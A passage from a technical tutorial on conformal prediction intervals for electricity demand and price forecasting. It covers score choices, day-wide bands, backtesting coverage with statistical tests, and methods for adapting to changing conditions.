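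Normalising helps when the size of the errors varies predictably, for example with wind speed or the hour of the day. Lei and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations whose noise grew steadily with x. Normalising reduced the average width of a 90% interval from 1.247 to 1.105, while average coverage stayed close to 90%. Fixed-width intervals had coverage above 90% where the noise was small and below 90% where it was large, while the coverage of normalised intervals stayed near 90% throughout. When the noise was constant, normalising made the intervals slightly wider, because estimating σ(x) only added error.

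A poor error model can make normalised intervals much worse than fixed ones. Suppose actual errors were at most twice the predicted size on 17 of the 19 calibration evenings. On the other two, the error model predicted 10 MW but the actual errors were 150 and 200 MW, giving scores of 15 and 20. The 18th smallest score is therefore 15. An evening with a predicted error of 100 MW then gets an interval of ±1,500 MW, although ±200 MW would usually be enough. The guarantee still holds, but the interval is too wide for the operator to use.

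Error models often go wrong because of their training data. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) explains that forecasters usually train σ(x) on the forecasting model's training errors, which are smaller than its errors on new data. A large neural network may fit its training data almost perfectly, so those errors are a poor guide to which new cases will be hard to forecast. Calibration then produces a large q, which restores average coverage but does not put the extra width where it is needed.

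One remedy is to add a constant to σ(x). With 50 MW added in the example, the two extreme scores fall to 2.5 and 3.3, q becomes 2.5, and the evening with a predicted error of 100 MW gets an interval of ±375 MW. Romano and colleagues found that such a constant improved their results considerably. Forecasters can also use cross-validation within the training set to fit σ(x) to errors on cases the forecasting model had not seen.

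### Conformalised quantile regression

A normalised interval is still symmetric around the forecast. Its width also depends on a typical error size, which may not be proportional to the quantiles that the forecaster needs. *Conformalised quantile regression* (CQR), which Romano and colleagues introduced, starts instead from a quantile regression model that predicts a lower bound L(x) and an upper bound U(x), and uses the calibration set to correct them:

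score = max{L(x) − y, y − U(x)}, which gives the interval from L(x) − q to U(x) + q.

The score is how far the outcome fell outside the predicted range. It is negative if the outcome fell inside, so q can be negative too. Suppose the model predicts a range of 4,800 to 5,300 MW. If q is 40 MW, the corrected interval is 4,760 to 5,340 MW. If the model's ranges have been too wide and q is −30 MW, the interval shrinks to 4,830 to 5,270 MW.

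Romano and colleagues compared the methods on 11 public datasets, including medical spending, bicycle rentals and concrete strength, using 20 random splits of each. The table gives the average results for 90% intervals, with width as a multiple of the average absolute outcome.

| Method | Neural network: width | Neural network: coverage | Random forest: width | Random forest: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
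| Absolute error | 2.16 | 89.9% | 2.24 | 90.0% |
| Normalised score | 1.81 | 90.0% | 1.82 | 90.0% |
| Quantile regression, uncorrected | 1.49 | 88.5% | 2.23 | 92.6% |
| CQR | 1.40 | 90.1% | 1.41 | 90.3% |

The correction widened ranges that were too narrow and shrank those that were too wide. CQR's intervals were narrower than those of both the fixed and the normalised version on 10 of the 11 datasets. Part of this advantage came from tuning. Romano and colleagues used cross-validation on the training data to choose which quantiles the model should predict, and left the calibration step to restore 90% coverage. Because random splits make the data exchangeable, these results give little evidence of how well CQR would keep its coverage in a changing power market.

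CQR is a good choice when the errors are skewed or vary in size, there are enough data to estimate the outer quantiles, and the forecaster knows the coverage level in advance. But it moves both bounds by the same number of megawatts in every forecast. If a quantile model is accurate at night but 200 MW too narrow at the evening peak, a single q for all hours will be too large for the night and too small for the peak. A neural network that estimates the two bounds separately can also predict a lower bound above the upper one, so the forecaster must check for this.

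### Separate corrections for the two bounds

The absolute-error and CQR scores don't determine how the misses are split between the two sides of the interval. In the reserve example, the error fell outside ±320 MW on only one evening, when demand exceeded the forecast by 460 MW. The upper limit of 320 MW is therefore only the 0.90 quantile of the error, not the 0.95 quantile.

Calibrating each bound separately fixes this. For a 90% interval that allows a 5% miss rate on each side, the forecaster uses k = ⌈(n + 1) × 0.95⌉ for each bound. When n = 19, k is also 19, so each bound uses the largest error in its direction. Demand exceeded the forecast by at most 460 MW and fell short by at most 310 MW, so the interval runs from 4,690 to 5,460 MW. It is 770 MW wide instead of 640 MW, but each bound now has its own 95% guarantee.

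The same method works on the output of a quantile regression:

interval from L(x) − q_L to U(x) + q_U,

where q_L comes from the calibration values of L(x) − y and q_U from those of y − U(x). If q_L is 20 MW and q_U is 90 MW, a predicted range of 4,800 to 5,300 MW becomes 4,780 to 5,390 MW.

Correcting the lower and upper bounds separately suits skewed errors and decisions with different costs on each side, because the two bounds can be calibrated at different levels. For the operator whose costs led to the choice of the 0.10 and 0.99 quantiles, the forecaster would calibrate the lower bound at 0.10 and the upper bound at 0.99.

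Correcting each bound separately gives a stronger guarantee but usually makes the intervals wider. In the tests of Romano and colleagues, separate corrections increased the average width of the neural network's CQR intervals from 1.40 to 1.58, with about the same coverage. In *On-line conformalized neural networks ensembles for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*, Brusaferri, Ballarino and colleagues (2024) nevertheless chose separate corrections because price distributions are skewed and have heavy tails. They also correct each of the 24 hours separately, so an upper bound that is too low at 18:00 does not affect the interval for 03:00. Each of the 48 corrections therefore has only one calibration error per day.

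### Bands for a whole day

A day-ahead forecaster issues 24 hourly intervals at once. If each has 90% coverage and the errors are independent, all 24 intervals contain the actual values on only about 8% of days (0.9²⁴). Real errors are correlated, since a cold front that raises demand at 17:00 usually raises it at 18:00 too. Misses therefore cluster on certain days, and more than 8% of days have none.

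If a plan requires all 24 hourly values to fall within their intervals, the cautious solution is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the allowed miss probability equally among the hours. For a 90% band over 24 hours, each hour may miss with probability 0.1/24, or about 0.42%, so each hourly interval needs about 99.58% coverage. The probability of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the hourly probabilities, which is 10%. The survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) points out that this bound holds however the hours depend on each other. *EMForecaster* (2025) applies the correction to forecasts in wireless networks.

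The rank argument must now treat each whole day as one case. It requires the days to be exchangeable with each other, but not the hours within a day. The benchmark study *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) makes a similar assumption for collections of time series, treating each complete series as one exchangeable unit.

If the hourly errors are independent, the Bonferroni band holds on about 90.5% of days, close to the 90% the operator asked for, so it is hardly wider than necessary. The more strongly the errors move together, the more excess width the band has. If the misses for every hour fell on the same days, the band would hold on 99.6% of days.

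The correction also requires a long calibration record, because each hour's k must not exceed n. A 90% band over 24 hours needs at least 239 calibration days. With exactly 239 days, the largest error in each hour sets that hour's width, so one unusual evening in eight months determines the width at 18:00. A 90% band over 96 quarter-hours needs at least 959 days.

The alternative is to give each past day a single score, its largest absolute error in any hour. The forecaster takes the k-th smallest of these scores as q and publishes forecast ± q for all 24 hours. All 24 outcomes lie inside the band exactly when the new day's largest error is at most q, so the earlier proof applies. With 19 past days, the band contains all 24 of the next day's outcomes with probability 18/20. Nine days are enough for a 90% guarantee, but coverage would then vary widely between calibration sets. Because the daily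 scores reflect how errors in different hours move together, the band doesn't become wider than necessary when the hours are correlated.

This band has the same width at every hour, usually set by the hours that are hardest to forecast. Dividing each error by the typical error for its hour before taking the day's largest lets the width vary by hour. If q is then 2.9 and typical errors are 60 MW at 03:00 and 200 MW at 18:00, the band is ±174 MW at 03:00 and ±580 MW at 18:00. The typical errors must come from data outside the calibration set. An operator concerned only with shortages can instead score each day by its largest positive error and publish an upper limit for the whole day.

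*Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* (2025) uses a method called Max-Rank, which replaces errors with ranks, for the movements of surgical tools. Applied to demand, Max-Rank would rank the calibration days by their error in each hour and score each day by its worst rank. This puts easy and hard hours on the same scale without estimating each hour's typical error. However, if the forecaster ranks only the calibration days, the new day is not treated like the others, and coverage can fall far below the target in small samples. With 19 calibration days and 24 independent hours, the limit for each hour would almost certainly be its largest past error. A new day would then have only a (19/20)²⁴, or 29%, chance of staying within all 24 limits.

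Averaging the errors over the day produces a different kind of region. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (He and Yang, 2026) divides the squared error for each hour ahead by its recent average and uses the mean over all hours as the score. It also gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current one, so the region can widen in difficult conditions. But the score allows a large error in one hour if the others are small. If q is 1.5 and the typical error at 18:00 is 200 MW, a day with perfect forecasts in the other 23 hours stays inside the region even if demand at 18:00 is 1,200 MW above its forecast. The largest scaled error is a better score for an operator who needs a firm limit for every hour.

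## Checking coverage on held-out data

The conformal guarantee assumes exchangeable data, but demand, prices and network traffic are not exchangeable. A forecaster therefore has to measure coverage by running the model through historical data. At each step, the model receives only what was known at the time, and the forecaster compares its interval with the outcome.

### Setting up the test

The forecaster first fixes the time at which each forecast is issued. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, 2026) tested forecasts for Great Britain's day-ahead auction and set this time at 09:20 on the day before delivery, when the auction stops taking orders. The models could use only data available by then. They had prices for the day of issue, which the auction had settled a day earlier, but none for the delivery day. For demand and wind, they used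 the latest forecasts published before 09:20, and for gas and carbon, the closing prices from two days before delivery.

The forecaster next divides the record into periods in chronological order. Besides the training and calibration periods, there must be a tuning period for choosing the model's settings, such as the size of a neural network, and a test period used only to measure the result. Agrawal and O'Sullivan first fitted their models on January 2023 to June 2024, chose the settings on July to December 2024 and tested on all 8,759 hours of 2025. Testing on a full year helps because intervals that reach their target coverage in May might miss it in January.

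In a *rolling-origin test*, the forecaster moves through the test period day by day, as an operator would, and updates the model as new outcomes arrive. Agrawal and O'Sullivan refitted their models every seven days on the latest 364 or 728 days of data. They recalculated one set of conformal corrections every day from the latest 60 days. A price from 2025 could therefore influence later forecasts, but not the forecast of that price or any earlier one.

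A rolling-origin test measures the whole procedure, including the updates. If an operator tests with weekly refitting and then refits only twice a year, the measured coverage may no longer apply.

### How a test can flatter the intervals

Test errors are too small if the model has information that it would lack in real use. A common mistake is to test a demand model on recorded temperatures when it will run on temperature forecasts. A less obvious one is to scale the inputs, or fill gaps in them, with averages from the whole dataset, which includes the test period. Agrawal and O'Sullivan calculated these averages separately within each training window.

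Revised data cause a similar problem. Market operators often correct their figures for weeks or months after publication, and a database usually holds only the latest version. Agrawal and O'Sullivan acknowledge that some of their inputs, settlement figures from two and seven days before delivery, came from later revisions than a forecaster would have had at 09:20. Their neural network did not use these inputs, so the leak can make only their other models look better than they are.

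Random splits can make a test almost worthless. If a forecaster assigns hours to training and test at random, the model may be trained on 17:00 and 19:00 on a January evening and tested on 18:00, which is much easier than forecasting the next day. Drawing the calibration and test hours at random from the same months also makes them exchangeable, so 90% conformal intervals will cover close to 90% of the test hours whatever happens in the market, which is no evidence that they will do so next month.

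Kath and Ziel nevertheless defend their random split of the training and calibration data as a protection against "seasonal overfitting", such as training a model only on data from spring to autumn. They split only past data. Each day, they randomly divided the latest 330 days of data into training and calibration sets, then forecast the next 24 hours. Their test therefore remained chronological, and it lasted 182 to 831 days, depending on the market.

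Choosing the calibration hours at random is a reasonable compromise, but it may make the intervals too narrow. These hours lie between training hours, so the model's errors on them may be smaller than its errors on a day after the training data end. A rolling-origin test can detect this problem as low coverage, so a random split is defensible for calibration but not for the test itself.

Tuning on the test period also makes coverage look better than it is. Suppose a forecaster tries 20 versions of a method on the same 365 days, and each has a true coverage of 88%. Each version has about a 12% chance of reaching 90% coverage on those days by luck. If the results were independent, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of the 20 did so, and the forecaster might publish that one. Versions of the same method usually give similar results, so the chance is lower in practice, but the problem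 remains.

Tuning can interfere with calibration in the same way. If the forecaster chose the settings because they worked well in certain months, errors from those months are likely to be too small for calibration. Agrawal and O'Sullivan calibrated one version of their intervals on the six months they had used for tuning, so they did not treat its result as fully independent.

### Coverage, width and their margin of error

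For N forecasts with lower bounds l, upper bounds u and outcomes y, the two basic measures are

empirical coverage = (number of cases with l ≤ y ≤ u) / N

mean width = (sum of all u − l) / N.

To compare series with different scales, some researchers divide the mean interval width by the range between the highest and lowest outcomes. This can be misleading for prices, because a single extreme price increases the range and makes every interval look narrow.

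*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) counts intervals as valid if their empirical coverage does not fall below the nominal level. By that rule, 90% intervals that cover 99% of outcomes are valid, although an operator who uses them to decide how much reserve to buy will buy too much. The rule is also too strict for small test sets, because intervals with a true coverage of exactly 90% will fall below 90% by chance in nearly half of all tests.

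This chance variation depends on the number of independent cases, N. If p is the true coverage, the standard error of empirical coverage is √[p(1 − p)/N]. For 90% intervals and the 8,759 hours of 2025, this gives 0.3 percentage points if the hours are independent. But a cold front or a power station failure can push prices outside their intervals for many hours in a row. If each day counts as only one observation, N is 365 and the standard error is 1.6 points.

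The true standard error usually lies between these figures. If misses in any two hours of the same day have a correlation of 0.2, a day carries as much information as 24/(1 + 23 × 0.2), or about 4.3, independent hours, and the standard error is about 0.8 points. The simple formula can be especially misleading for network data. A link measured every five minutes produces 105,120 readings a year, for which the formula gives a standard error of 0.09 points. This is far too small if one busy evening can cause dozens of misses.

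A forecaster can estimate the uncertainty in measured coverage by resampling whole days, which keeps each day's hours together. The forecaster draws 365 days at random from the test year, with replacement, calculates coverage, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error. If misses often continue for several days, it is better to draw whole weeks.

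Published comparisons do not always hold out enough data to check coverage. Lee, Xu and Xie (2024), in *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction*, used one week of wind speeds at 15-minute intervals and kept the last fifth for testing, which is about 134 readings or less than a day and a half. Their method covered 91% of outcomes and an established method covered 88%. Even if the readings were independent, the standard errors of these figures would be about 2.5 and 2.8 points. They report a standard deviation of 0.3 points for their own method, but it comes from five trials on the same week and does not measure how coverage would vary from week to week.

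If the forecaster sets the interval width only once, the calibration set adds uncertainty to measured coverage. With 99 independent calibration errors, the calibration set alone gives coverage a standard deviation of 3.0 points. Testing on 365 independent days raises the standard deviation of measured coverage to about 3.4 points. A result of 85% is therefore weak evidence that the method is faulty. It is much stronger evidence that these particular intervals are too narrow, because the test days alone contribute a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points.

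### Testing the miss rate

The standard test of whether a miss rate matches its nominal level comes from banking. Banks report their value at risk as a loss that they should exceed on only, say, 1% of days, and supervisors need to check that claim. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed comparing how well the observed and nominal miss rates explain the record. With m misses in N forecasts, an observed miss rate r = m/N and a nominal miss rate α, the test statistic is

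LR = 2 × [(N − m) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − α)) + m × ln(r/α)].

The likelihood ratio (LR) is zero when r equals α and grows as the two move apart. If the true miss rate is α and misses are independent, LR exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose 90% intervals contain 310 of 365 daily outcomes. There are 55 misses instead of the expected 36.5, so r is 0.151 and

LR = 2 × [310 × ln(0.849/0.9) + 55 × ln(0.151/0.1)] ≈ 9.2.

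The test statistic is well above 3.84. Calibrated intervals would produce a value this high in only about one test in 400, so the forecaster should conclude that the intervals being tested are too narrow.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. With 365 days of data, the intervals pass if they miss on 26 to 48 days, an empirical coverage of 86.8% to 92.9%. If true coverage is 87%, the test detects the problem only about 44% of the time.

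Miscalibration is also hard to detect at high coverage levels, where misses are rare. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) gives Kupiec's figures for a bank whose losses exceed its reported 1% limit 3% of the time. One year of daily data reveals the error 65% of the time, and two years about 90% of the time. A grid operator that checks a 99% reserve requirement once a day faces the same difficulty.

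Campbell also describes a simpler statistic, z = (r − α)/√[α(1 − α)/N], which is the gap between the two rates measured in standard errors. In the example it is 3.2, above the usual threshold of 1.96. It can be calculated even when there are no misses, a case in which the LR formula contains the logarithm of zero.

Both statistics assume independent misses, so they give false alarms on hourly data. One of Agrawal and O'Sullivan's models covered 89.3% of the hours in 2025. That is 2.2 standard errors below 90% if all 8,759 hours are independent, but less than half a standard error if each day counts as one case. A common solution is to test each hour of the day separately, with 365 cases in each test. About one test in 20 fails by chance, so one or two failures among the 24 are no cause for concern.

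### Testing whether misses cluster

Intervals can have the right overall miss rate and still miss for days in a row. In *Evaluating interval forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) objected that most earlier work checked only this rate, and proposed testing whether one miss makes another more likely.

Suppose 90% intervals for evening demand miss on 36 of 365 days. Kupiec's statistic is about 0.01, an almost perfect result. But all the misses fall in 12 separate cold spells of three days each. The following table counts the hits and misses on the day after each hit and each miss.

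| | Hit next day | Miss next day | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a hit | 316 | 12 | 3.7% |
| After a miss | 12 | 24 | 66.7% |

If misses were independent, both rows would show about 10%. Christoffersen's test compares the likelihood of the record under two separate miss rates with its likelihood under a single rate. Here the statistic is about 86, and the threshold is again 3.84. These intervals are too wide on ordinary days and far too narrow in cold weather. An operator could have improved them by widening the interval after each miss.

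Campbell uses the bank capital rules of the time to show why it matters whether misses cluster. Supervisors counted the days in the last 250 on which a bank's losses exceeded a level it should exceed on only 1% of days, and raised its capital requirement if there were more than four. Eight such days spread over the year would have raised the requirement and four in a row would not, even though a run of unexpected losses may be harder to survive. For a grid operator, misses on consecutive days could drain the same batteries or hydro reservoirs each time.

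When forecasts overlap, the test has to allow for misses that cluster even though every interval is ideal. A day-ahead forecaster issues all 24 intervals at once, so intervals for neighbouring hours will often miss together. It makes more sense to compare the same hour on successive days, though even these may be too close. If the forecaster issues tomorrow's demand intervals this morning, it doesn't yet know this evening's demand, so a miss tonight cannot influence tomorrow's interval. The comparison should then be between days at least two apart.

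Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011) point out in *Testing interval forecasts* that Christoffersen's test detects only dependence between consecutive forecasts, so it can overlook misses that tend to recur on the same weekday. They instead divide the record into blocks, such as 25 days, and count the misses in each. With calibrated 90% intervals and independent misses, the counts for 25-day blocks follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 2.5. A wrong average count means the miss rate is wrong. If the average is right but some blocks have far too many misses and others hardly any, the misses cluster.

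In work on Christoffersen's test, "conditional coverage" means that the miss rate stays at its nominal level regardless of earlier misses. The term is broader in work on conformal prediction, where the condition can include the weather, the hour or anything else the forecaster knows. Intervals could therefore pass Christoffersen's test and still miss too often when the wind drops.

### The Winkler score

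To compare intervals that differ in both coverage and width, forecasters need a single score. The *Winkler score* of an interval from l to u with nominal miss rate α is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearer bound, if it lies outside).

Lower scores are better. If a 90% interval for a price runs from €40 to €80 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and the price is €60, the score is the interval's width, 40. If the price is €100, it lies €20 above the upper bound, so the score is 40 + 20 × 20 = 440.

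The factor 2/α makes the average score lowest when the bounds are the correct quantiles. In the example, raising the upper bound by €1 adds 1 to the score every time but subtracts 20 whenever the price is higher still. As under the cost-ratio rule, the best upper bound is therefore the 0.95 quantile and, by the same reasoning, the best lower bound is the 0.05 quantile. The score equals the sum of the two bounds' pinball losses, multiplied by 2/α. *CREDO* (2026), which describes a method for building intervals, uses an average of such scores as indirect evidence of conditional coverage, because the score is lowest when the bounds match the true quantiles in each situation.

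The score also increases with the size of a miss. Suppose two sets of 90% intervals both have a mean width of €40 and miss 10% of the time. If the misses average €5 in one set and €50 in the other, the mean scores are 40 + 0.1 × 20 × 5 = 50 and 40 + 0.1 × 20 × 50 = 140.

Because of this sensitivity, a few extreme hours can decide which model scores better. One price €1,000 above the upper bound adds 20,000 to the year's total, or 2.3 to the average over 8,759 hours. A forecaster should check whether the difference between two models is larger than chance would explain. Agrawal and O'Sullivan used the *Diebold–Mariano test*, which takes the difference between two models' losses on each day and compares its average with its day-to-day variation, allowing for correlation between neighbouring days. They applied the test to the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which extends pinball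 loss to the whole predicted distribution. They approximated the CRPS from 11 quantiles.

The Winkler score penalises misses above and below the interval equally. If shortages cost an operator far more than surpluses, it should compare models by pinball loss at the quantile level that matches those costs.

### Diagrams, rolling windows and groups

A *reliability diagram* checks many quantiles at once. For each nominal level on the horizontal axis, it plots the share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. If only 90% of outcomes lie at or below the predicted 0.95 quantile, the point falls below the diagonal. An operator who used that quantile as an upper bound would have shortages twice as often as planned.

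A related chart, the *probability integral transform* (PIT) histogram, shows where each outcome fell within its predicted distribution. It is flat if the forecasts are calibrated. Peaks at both ends mean the distributions are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide. Both charts average over the whole test, so bounds that are too low in winter and too high in summer can still look right.

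Forecasters should also report the miss rates above and below the interval separately. Kupiec's test works for each bound on its own, with α set to 0.05 for each side of a 90% interval.

*Rolling coverage* is the share of hits in the last m forecasts, recalculated at every step. It can show when intervals began to fail, for example after a change in market rules. But short windows are noisy. If misses are independent, calibrated 90% intervals cover 80% or less of outcomes in about 7% of 30-day windows, so a year's chart will probably include at least one such dip. Lee and colleagues use rolling coverage to approximate conditional coverage at a given time, but the approximation is rough because each window mixes nights with evenings and calm days with windy ones.

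Measuring coverage by group checks conditional coverage more directly. A forecaster might report it for each hour of the day, for weekdays and holidays, and for days when the forecast supply margin is tight. These groups are defined only by what was known when the forecast was issued. Coverage for groups defined by the outcome, such as hours when prices turned out to be very high, needs more careful interpretation.

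Forecasters should choose the groups before looking at the test results. If a forecaster makes 24 independent comparisons at the 5% level, there is a 71% chance that at least one will look like a failure even if every interval is calibrated. A forecaster who chooses the groups afterwards can also define them in a way that hides a real failure. Agrawal and O'Sullivan fixed their price thresholds before examining the test year. Coverage estimates for small groups also have large margins of error. For a group of 52 hours, the standard error is 4.2 points even if the hours are independent, and much larger if they all come from a few days.

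### Using a classifier to find weak spots

Checking coverage by group finds failures only in the groups the forecaster chose to check. No method can guarantee the right coverage in every situation without further assumptions about the data, so researchers have recently worked on better ways to measure it. This is easy in simulations. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) draws 1,000 outcomes for each simulated case and counts how many fall inside the interval. In real data, each evening happens only once, so any estimate has to combine similar evenings.

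*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to predict from the forecast's inputs whether the outcome will fall inside its interval. If coverage is 90% whatever the inputs, no classifier can do better in the long run than always answering "90%". If a classifier does better on cases it has not seen, conditional coverage has failed.

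The version they recommend measures the average gap between actual and nominal coverage. For a 90% interval, each test case receives points according to whether the classifier expected coverage above or below 90%:

- If it expected more than 90%, a hit scores +0.1 and a miss −0.9.
- If it expected less than 90%, a hit scores −0.1 and a miss +0.9.

In the earlier example, the intervals cover 95% of outcomes in 21 hours of the day and 55% in the three hours of the evening peak. A classifier that recognises the peak scores an average of 0.05 in the other hours and 0.35 in the peak hours. The overall score is (21 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.35)/24 = 0.0875, so coverage is on average 8.75 percentage points away from its target, although marginal coverage is exactly 90%. A classifier that failed to recognise the peak would score lower. Apart from chance variation, the method can therefore understate the problem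 but not overstate it, and a score near zero does not prove that conditional coverage is right.

Braun and colleagues compared their measure with older ones on simulated data with eight inputs, only one of which affected the size of the errors. One set of intervals had a fixed width, and its coverage missed the target by 9.8 points on average. The other used the true quantiles and had no gap. The table shows the estimates from 1,500 test cases.

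| Measure | Fixed-width intervals | True quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, classifier | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Average gap, groups formed by clustering | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Coverage in the worst slice of the data | 74% | 79% |

The clustered groups could not distinguish the two sets, because they mixed cases with large and small errors. The search for the worst slice wrongly found a serious failure in the perfect intervals, because among many slices some will have low coverage by chance. Braun and colleagues suggest LightGBM, a fast decision-tree program, as the default classifier. On eight real datasets, it detected an average gap about twice as large as the clustered groups did.

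Their method assumes that test cases are independent, but those in energy and network data are not. If the forecaster assigns hours to the classifier's training and test sets at random, the classifier may learn that a certain cold day had many misses and then recognise other hours from that day. It would appear to predict misses that nobody could have foreseen. Keeping all the hours of each week in the same set reduces this risk.

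Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also train a classifier in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, but use its predicted coverage directly. They average the shortfall and the excess from the target separately across all cases. Both averages are 4.4 points in the evening-peak example, and they are always equal when average coverage is exactly on target. They also report the share of cases that fall short and the average shortfall among those cases, which is more useful to an operator. Here those figures would be 12.5% of hours and 35 points. However, random errors in the classifier's predictions count as gaps in coverage, so with few data the index may indicate a problem where none exists. Braun and colleagues avoid this by comparing the predictions with actual hits and misses on unseen cases.

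### What to publish with a coverage figure

O'Connor and colleagues list the absence of standardised benchmarks among the continuing problems of electricity price forecasting. An outsider therefore can't judge a coverage figure without details of the test behind it:

- the moment of issue, the inputs available then, and whether any of them were later revisions
- the dates of the training, tuning, calibration and test periods, any overlap between them, and how often the forecaster updated the model and the intervals
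- the nominal coverage, the empirical coverage, and the miss rates above and below
- the number of test days as well as the number of forecasts, with a margin of error that allows for dependence between hours
- the mean width and Winkler score, beside those of a simple method on the same test
- a test for clustering, or at least the longest run of misses
- coverage by hour and by groups fixed in advance, with the number of cases in each
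- the number of versions tried, and any changes made after seeing the test results

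## Keeping coverage when conditions change

Intervals that passed a rolling-origin test on last year's data can still fail this year, because the test covers only changes that happened last year. Forecasters can adjust the intervals during use, and the right adjustment depends on how the data depart from exchangeability.

### Dependence, seasons and breaks

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes temporal dependence from distribution shift. Temporal dependence means that each value carries information about the next. A hot day is usually followed by another, so a model that forecast too little demand today will probably do so again tomorrow.

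Under *distribution shift*, the probabilities themselves change. The change may be seasonal, gradual (as when more homes install solar panels), or abrupt. Stocker and colleagues give the example of a website whose daily traffic permanently triples on December 1, after a viral video. Intervals calibrated on errors from January to November are then too narrow on every later day.

Calm and volatile periods can also alternate without any permanent change. If the calibration errors all come from a calm period, the intervals will be too narrow when volatility returns.

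A longer calibration record helps with dependence and alternating volatility because it includes more of the conditions the series passes through. After a permanent break, a longer record is harmful because more of its errors come from conditions that no longer exist.

### What mild dependence costs

The proof behind split conformal prediction does not apply to time series, yet the method's intervals often achieve close to their nominal coverage on them. Barber and Pananjady (2025) explain this good coverage in *Predictive inference for time series*. In their simulation, each forecast error is the sum of t + 1 consecutive random shocks, so errors up to t steps apart are correlated. They built 90% intervals from n calibration errors and measured coverage over a million trials for each setting. The loss of coverage looked proportional to t/n, and they proved a bound of this form for a wide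 class of series.

An earlier bound on the loss of coverage was of the order of √(t/n), where t is how long dependence lasts and n is the number of calibration errors. The newer bound is of the order of t/n. If dependence lasts 24 hours and there are 2,400 hourly calibration errors, the expected loss falls from 10 percentage points to 1, ignoring constant factors.

The proof uses the *switch coefficient*, which is defined on the series of calibration cases followed by the new case. Deleting a block of τ consecutive values from this series leaves two pieces. The coefficient measures how much swapping them changes the joint distribution, averaged over the possible places to cut. It is zero for exchangeable data. If dependence fades within τ steps, the two pieces are almost independent and their order hardly matters. Deleting τ of the n errors can move the new error's rank by at most τ places,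 which roughly explains the ratio t/n.

The result also holds for models that use recent outcomes as inputs. But it holds only if dependence is short compared with the calibration record and the distribution of the series stays the same. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, simulated errors that each equalled 0.99 times the previous one plus noise, which stay correlated for well over 100 steps. With 500 calibration errors, 90% intervals covered only 72.6% of the next 500 values, and the misses came in long runs.

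### Recent and weighted calibration errors

The simplest remedy for drift is to calibrate on a rolling window of the latest m errors. A shorter window adapts faster, but its coverage varies more by chance, as with any small calibration set.

Suppose the window holds the last 100 errors, which are normally distributed, and the errors suddenly double in size. Coverage of a 90% interval drops to about 59%. It recovers to about 81% after 50 steps, when half the window is new, and to 90% only when the last old error has left. Full recovery takes about four days with hourly errors, but more than three months with a separate window for each hour of the day.

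*Weighted conformal prediction* gradually reduces the influence of old errors. It gives each calibration error a weight between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, such as 0.99^k for an error k steps old. It treats the unknown new error as infinite and gives it weight 1. The interval's half-width q is the smallest value for which errors up to q have at least a share 1 − α of the total weight. If all weights are 1, this is the ordinary split conformal formula.

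With a factor of 0.99, an error 69 steps old counts half as much as a new one. However long the record is, the weights of the real errors add up to less than 99, so the infinite error has more than 1% of the total weight. Intervals with a nominal coverage of 99% or more are therefore infinitely wide. With a factor of 0.95, the same is true at 95% or more. The 99.5% level that the Nordic grid operators use would need a factor above 0.995, and a factor that high makes the method slow to adapt.

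With weighting, the loss of coverage is at most a weighted sum of distances, one for each calibration case, as Wang and Girolimetto (2026) summarise in *conformalForecast*, a paper on a software package for these methods. Each distance measures how much the distribution of the whole series would change if that case and the new one swapped places. Errors from similar conditions can therefore have large weights with little loss of coverage.

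Some newer methods weight past errors by the similarity of conditions, because the most recent conditions are not always the closest match to current ones. Stocker and colleagues give the example of a heatwave, which may resemble one from two years ago more than it resembles last week. The method of Lee and colleagues compares the latest run of errors with every earlier run of the same length and gives more weight to errors that followed similar runs.

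### Refreshed residuals: EnbPI and SPCI

*Ensemble batch prediction intervals* (EnbPI), which Chen Xu and Yao Xie introduced in 2021, need no separate calibration set. The forecaster follows four steps:

1. Train perhaps 25 copies of the model, each on a random resample of the past data.
2. Forecast each past case with only those copies whose resample left it out, average these forecasts, and record the error.
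3. Forecast each new case with the average of all copies, and take the width of the interval from the pool of recorded errors.
4. After each batch of outcomes, add the new errors to the pool and drop the oldest.

The method achieves approximate coverage if the series is stationary and the dependence between observations fades as the time between them grows. Its initial errors may be too small, for the same reason as in a random split.

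EnbPI also leaves the models unchanged and adjusts only the interval width. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* points out that EnbPI therefore adapts slowly to abrupt changes. If demand rises permanently by 300 MW, a symmetric interval has to grow by up to 300 MW on both sides, although only the upper side needs to.

EnbPI gives all forecasts at any one time intervals of the same width. In *sequential predictive conformal inference* (SPCI), Xu and Xie replaced the pooled quantile with a quantile regression that predicts the size of the next error from the pattern of recent errors. The interval can then widen before a volatile hour instead of after it.

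Lee and colleagues compared these methods on hourly solar radiation data from Atlanta for 2018, using a random forest as the forecasting model. They tested on the last fifth of the year, about 1,750 hours.

| Method | Coverage (target 90%) | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 89% | 142.0 |
| EnbPI | 87% | 106.0 |
| SPCI | 92% | 84.2 |
| Learned weights (Lee and colleagues) | 90% | 48.8 |

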